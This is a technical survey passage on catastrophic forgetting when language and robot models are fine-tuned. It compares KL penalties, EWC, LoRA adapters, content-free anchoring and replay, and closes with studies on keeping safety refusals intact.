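When a language model acts as a policy, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. Most models first learn to predict human text. Developers then train them further, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Either method can damage abilities the model already had. The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

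### The penalty towards a reference model

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta;x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

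The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. The always-correct policy closest to the reference model has a KL divergence from it of $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6 nats. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty for this policy is 0.23, while the expected reward rises by 0.99, so the penalty does not stop the model from learning the task. Among correct answers, the penalty favours those that were already more probable under the reference model.

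### Which behaviour the penalty covers

The KL divergence between whole responses is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. The states in this average are the training prompts, each followed by text that the current model wrote. The GRPO objective in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) has the same structure, with prompts from the training set and responses from a recent version of the policy. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the penalty never measures how the model responds to a dangerous request or a question in French. It protects those skills only indirectly, through the shared weights, as kickstarting does.

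The usual KL penalty, which measures divergence from the new policy to the reference policy, also does little to discourage dropping a behaviour entirely, as long as the remaining behaviour was common before. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by either of two methods, each half the time, and the new model uses only the first. The divergence is 0.69 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.035 at $\beta=0.05$. Measured in the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite.

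*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) gives an example of the first gap. It trains a language model with an off-policy algorithm in which the same model also does supporting tasks, such as improving a proposed action. The model receives instructions for these tasks but is not trained on them. In every run, it eventually lost the ability to follow the instructions, and its score fell to zero. Penalizing the KL divergence from the initial model on the supporting tasks prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but this did not improve the final performance much.

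EWC can in principle protect more skills than the usual KL penalty, because its Fisher information can be computed on any inputs available at the start of training. If those inputs were the new task's prompts, EWC would roughly imitate the KL penalty and miss the same skills, so it needs inputs that exercise the old skills. Finding them is harder for a language model than for a robot with three earlier tasks, because nobody can list everything the model can do. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CFA* that a set of real examples guaranteed to cover general ability would have to span nearly all the pretraining data.

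### Storage and low-rank adapters

For a model with 7 billion weights, EWC stores an anchor and a diagonal Fisher of 7 billion numbers each, which together take 28 GB at 16 bits per number. Training all the weights with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, so EWC increases memory use by about a quarter. If the run already keeps a reference model for a KL penalty, that copy can serve as the anchor, and EWC adds only the 14 GB for the Fisher.

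Many developers avoid training all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W=W_0+BA .$$

For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $W_0$, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. At rank $r = 32$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim et al., 2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter for a 7-billion-weight robot model has about 100 million weights. Storing an anchor and Fisher values for the adapter alone would take 0.4 GB.

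A Fisher for the adapter weights is a poor way to protect the original model's capabilities. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero, so that training begins from the original model. Changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero, so the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero, and the Fisher would give every weight in $A$ zero importance. An alternative is to compute the Fisher for the full matrix and penalize $\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\,(BA)_{ij}^2$. This needs no separate copy of the original weights, since the frozen $W_0$ is still in memory, but if every matrix has an adapter, the Fisher is as large as it would be for full fine-tuning.

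*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) proposes EWC-LoRA for learning a sequence of tasks and develops it on vision transformers. After each task, the method merges the adapter into the main weights. Like online EWC, it keeps only these weights and one accumulated diagonal Fisher information matrix.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models per method with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved.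 Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues found the same with models from two families. The table shows the results for their larger models in percentage points. The gain is the improvement on the trained task, and the drop is the average loss on other tasks, including two tests of safe behaviour.

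| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
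| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy data. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, whereas written demonstrations may be answers it would almost never give. For example, a model might give correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. The nearest policy that is always right gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92 nats. Training on demonstrations that always show B pushes the divergence to 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradients converge to the nearest policy that is always right. Ordinary gradient steps also favour the more likely answer, so in this example they would end between 0.92 nats and 1.20 nats, the divergence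 if the model always answered A.

The experiments support this explanation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry task, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found mild or no forgetting with supervised fine-tuning when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating the answers only once, before training, was not enough to achieve this.

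*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a related account for a simple one-layer classifier. Demonstrations have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers even when every demonstration is correct. Exact policy gradients from a symmetric start don't do this, because all correct answers receive the same reward. Another, simpler cause may be the size of the weight changes. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) measured much larger changes under supervised fine-tuning in every layer, and notes that the pattern of forgetting might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes.

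#### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their link between KL divergence and forgetting most closely on a small network. They trained it to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. The KL divergence from the original network to the new one, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting on the clothing task better than any other quantity they compared. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

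The same comparison included the squared weight change weighted by a Fisher computed on the old task's inputs, which is very close to EWC's penalty. Its $R^2$ was 0.58, better than the 0.34 for the sum of absolute weight changes but far below the KL divergence's. One would expect this if the weights moved beyond the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate. The result doesn't settle how well EWC works, because none of these networks was trained with the penalty, which would have kept the weights closer to the anchor.

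Shenfeld and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So in this network, forgetting depended more on the answers it learned to give than on the training algorithm.

Others doubt that the KL divergence is enough to predict forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and also found that the divergence did not fully predict forgetting. In that study, supervised fine-tuning learned the task faster than reinforcement learning but did more damage to the groups of attention heads that supported earlier abilities.

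#### Losses that an average hides

An average over many benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. Kumar and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on one narrow task at a time. After the 2-billion-parameter version was trained on medical images, its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 26.9%. After training on visual puzzles, the average over ten benchmarks had fallen by only 0.7%, but the score on the worst-affected benchmark had fallen by 24.8% of its original value.

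Supervised fine-tuning was still worse on the medical task, with a loss of 78.8% on the worst benchmark. Four text-only models forgot far less under reinforcement learning than the vision-language models did, which fits the earlier findings. Reinforcement learning apparently causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in most settings tested, but a model can still lose two thirds of a skill.

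Taking the worst of ten scores exaggerates small losses, because random error alone will make one of the ten look bad. On one chart-reading benchmark, the standard error was a tenth of the score. Losses below about 10% on this measure are therefore hard to tell from no loss, while losses of 30% or more are much larger than the tests' random error. However, most configurations had only one training run, and results can differ a lot between runs.

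### The case for dropping the KL penalty

Several research groups have removed the KL term when training models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) summarizes their argument that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so penalizing this movement is counterproductive. Removing the term also saves the memory and computation of running a reference model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with the penalty took 37% longer per step than unpenalized training with a closely related algorithm.

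The evidence on forgetting mostly supports dropping the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with $\beta=0.05$ and with $\beta=0$ and got a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Kumar and colleagues found that the penalty did not reliably prevent forgetting. In one comparison on the small model Gemma 4 E2B, the largest drop on any benchmark was 52.7% with the penalty and 13.4% without it. Their values of $\beta$ were low, at most 0.01 on Qwen3-VL, so a stronger penalty might have done better. But the penalty applies only to the training prompts, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve a model's ability to count while the model trains on medical images.

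*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the KL penalty, and that a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that value, if a 1,000-token response diverges by a full nat at every token, the penalty lowers the reward by only 0.1, so it mainly guards against extreme changes. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO also collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. However, that term measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch, so it acted as a trust region and didn't anchor the model to a fixed policy.

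*Scaling Up RL* keeps the KL penalty because it preserves variety in the model's answers and stops the model from drifting towards spurious rewards. As training goes on, the penalty can dominate the loss and almost stop learning, so the paper periodically resets the reference model to a recent version of the policy. Like the moving anchor in online EWC, this lets the model keep learning, but the penalty no longer pulls it back towards the original model. Unlike online EWC, which keeps its old Fisher values, a reset KL penalty retains no information about what mattered earlier.

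### EWC with reinforcement learning

Few studies have tested EWC directly in reinforcement learning of large models. Two studies from 2026 did, one with vision-language models and the other with robot models that take natural-language instructions.

#### Vision-language models

Kumar and colleagues combined EWC with GSPO, a method related to GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each whole response. They estimated the Fisher information on real images and texts covering five kinds of ability. The table shows the results for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL after 600 training steps. "Worst" is the relative change on the benchmark whose score fell the most.

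| Method | Navigation: accuracy | Worst | Medical images: accuracy | Worst | Puzzles: accuracy | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 78.7% | −27.9% | 99.0% | −49.9% | 87.0% | −39.8% |
| GSPO with EWC | 51.1% | −17.0% | 84.5% | −0.2% | 88.2% | −25.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 75.7% | −33.2% | 99.2% | −36.0% | 86.0% | −28.4% |
| CFA | 87.0% | −3.5% | 98.5% | −0.3% | 90.8% | −9.1% |

At this size, EWC reduced the worst loss on all three tasks, but it slowed learning on navigation and medical images, though not on puzzles. This pattern resembles the one from simulated robots. In these runs, EWC protected old abilities better than the KL penalty on training prompts did.

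In the 4-billion-weight model, by contrast, the score for reading documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8% after EWC training on medical images, a relative loss of 94.1%. Kumar and colleagues blame an outdated Fisher. They calculated how far the weights can move before the quadratic formula becomes unreliable, and found that the weights passed this limit after about 120 steps. An outdated Fisher explains why EWC would stop protecting the model, but it doesn't easily explain why the result was worse than with no penalty. Unpenalized training at this size lost 25% to 39% on the worst benchmark for medical images and puzzles. A penalty too strong for the learning rate could cause such damage, and so could one unlucky run. Repeating the run with other seeds and a smaller $\lambda$ would help separate these explanations.

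Content-free anchoring (CFA) is an output penalty computed on sequences of random tokens. Before training, the starting model processes 1,280 of these sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. At each position, the method stores the average embedding of the model's predicted next token (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). During training, the current model processes batches of the same sequences, and the loss includes the squared distance between its average embeddings and the stored ones. Positions where the starting model spread its probability over a few plausible tokens count most.

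Random text can help protect the ability to count objects because the penalty only has to detect weight changes that alter the model's behaviour, and random inputs can reveal many of these. On navigation, the same penalty had a worst loss of 14.1% with real images and texts, compared with 3.5% with random tokens. With only 320 sequences, real examples did better. If an embedding has 2,048 numbers, CFA needs more storage than EWC, because it stores 5.4 billion numbers, while EWC would add 4 billion for a model of this size.

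#### Robot models

Hu and colleagues used GRPO and LoRA, without a KL penalty, to train a 7-billion-parameter robot model on sequences of five simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They compared plain sequential training, usually the baseline that forgets most, with EWC and other methods over three seeds. Success rates are in percent, and forgetting is in percentage points.

| Task set | Before training | Plain: final success | EWC: final success | Plain: forgetting | EWC: forgetting |
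|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 56.9 | 81.2 | 66.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Different objects | 55.6 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Long tasks | 83.0 | 89.8 | 86.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 |

Plain training caused hardly any forgetting, so EWC only slowed learning. EWC did not help on tasks held out of training either. For spatial arrangements, success on held-out tasks was 57.1% with plain training and 52.6% with EWC. Hu and colleagues searched for $\lambda$ within a factor of ten of the published values and used $10^6$. A very small $\lambda$ would have made EWC almost identical to plain training, so the large gaps in final success suggest that they did not try low enough values.

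They then removed parts of the recipe and measured forgetting on the spatial tasks. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning raised forgetting to 78.7 points. Training all the weights instead of an adapter raised it to 40.9 points, and with a small network of 12 million weights it was 11.4 points. EWC might have been useful in these settings, but Hu and colleagues did not test it there.

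The effect of removing LoRA may also be partly an artefact of the learning rate. The run that trained all the weights kept the adapter's learning rate, but full training usually needs a lower one. The run's forgetting score and final success rate of 7.3% imply that its success rate just after training on each of the first four tasks averaged at most 50%. The model had started at 56.9%, so training had evidently become unstable, which is a different problem from forgetting a skill after learning it well.

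Hu and colleagues used the Fisher to explain why large models forget less. They measured the average importance of the weights that the new task's gradient $g$ changes,

$$E_F=\frac{\sum_i F_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

with the largest Fisher value rescaled to 1. This was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, so the large model's updates fell mostly on weights that mattered little to its earlier training. That is the spare capacity Kirkpatrick and colleagues counted on when they designed EWC. The comparison is rough, since the scaling depends on a single extreme weight in each network.

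### Protecting refusals

Neither of these studies measured whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. The closest evidence on EWC comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to refuse harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. "Replay" refers to DER, a method that stores safety prompts and penalizes changes in the model's outputs on them.

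| Later training | Attack success: no protection | EWC | Replay | Task score: no protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 44.8% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 8.5% | 18.9% |

EWC helped in every case, but after the mathematics training the model still answered nearly half of the harmful prompts. The task scores suggest that the penalty was too weak for mathematics, where it barely lowered the score, and too strong for programming, where it more than halved the score. Another likely cause of the harmful answers is that a well-trained model refuses with high confidence, and the Fisher information gives little weight to confident decisions.

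Replay needed 250 to 500 stored safety examples, which take up far less storage than a Fisher information estimate. But in tests where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model with replay refused up to 16.1% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% without protection. Alssum and colleagues did not include EWC in these tests.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits an adapter's update into a part that affects alignment and a part that serves the new task, and applies a Fisher-weighted penalty only to the first. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix as a diagnostic, computing it on harmful prompts paired with refusals to find the directions in which a small weight change disturbs refusals most. The harm from fine-tuning then depends on how steep these directions are and how far training moves the weights along them. In the paper's experiments, training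 on 5,000 ordinary examples disrupted refusals, and 50 safety examples were enough for the recovery step. When a few safety examples are available, replaying them is therefore simpler than storing billions of importance values.
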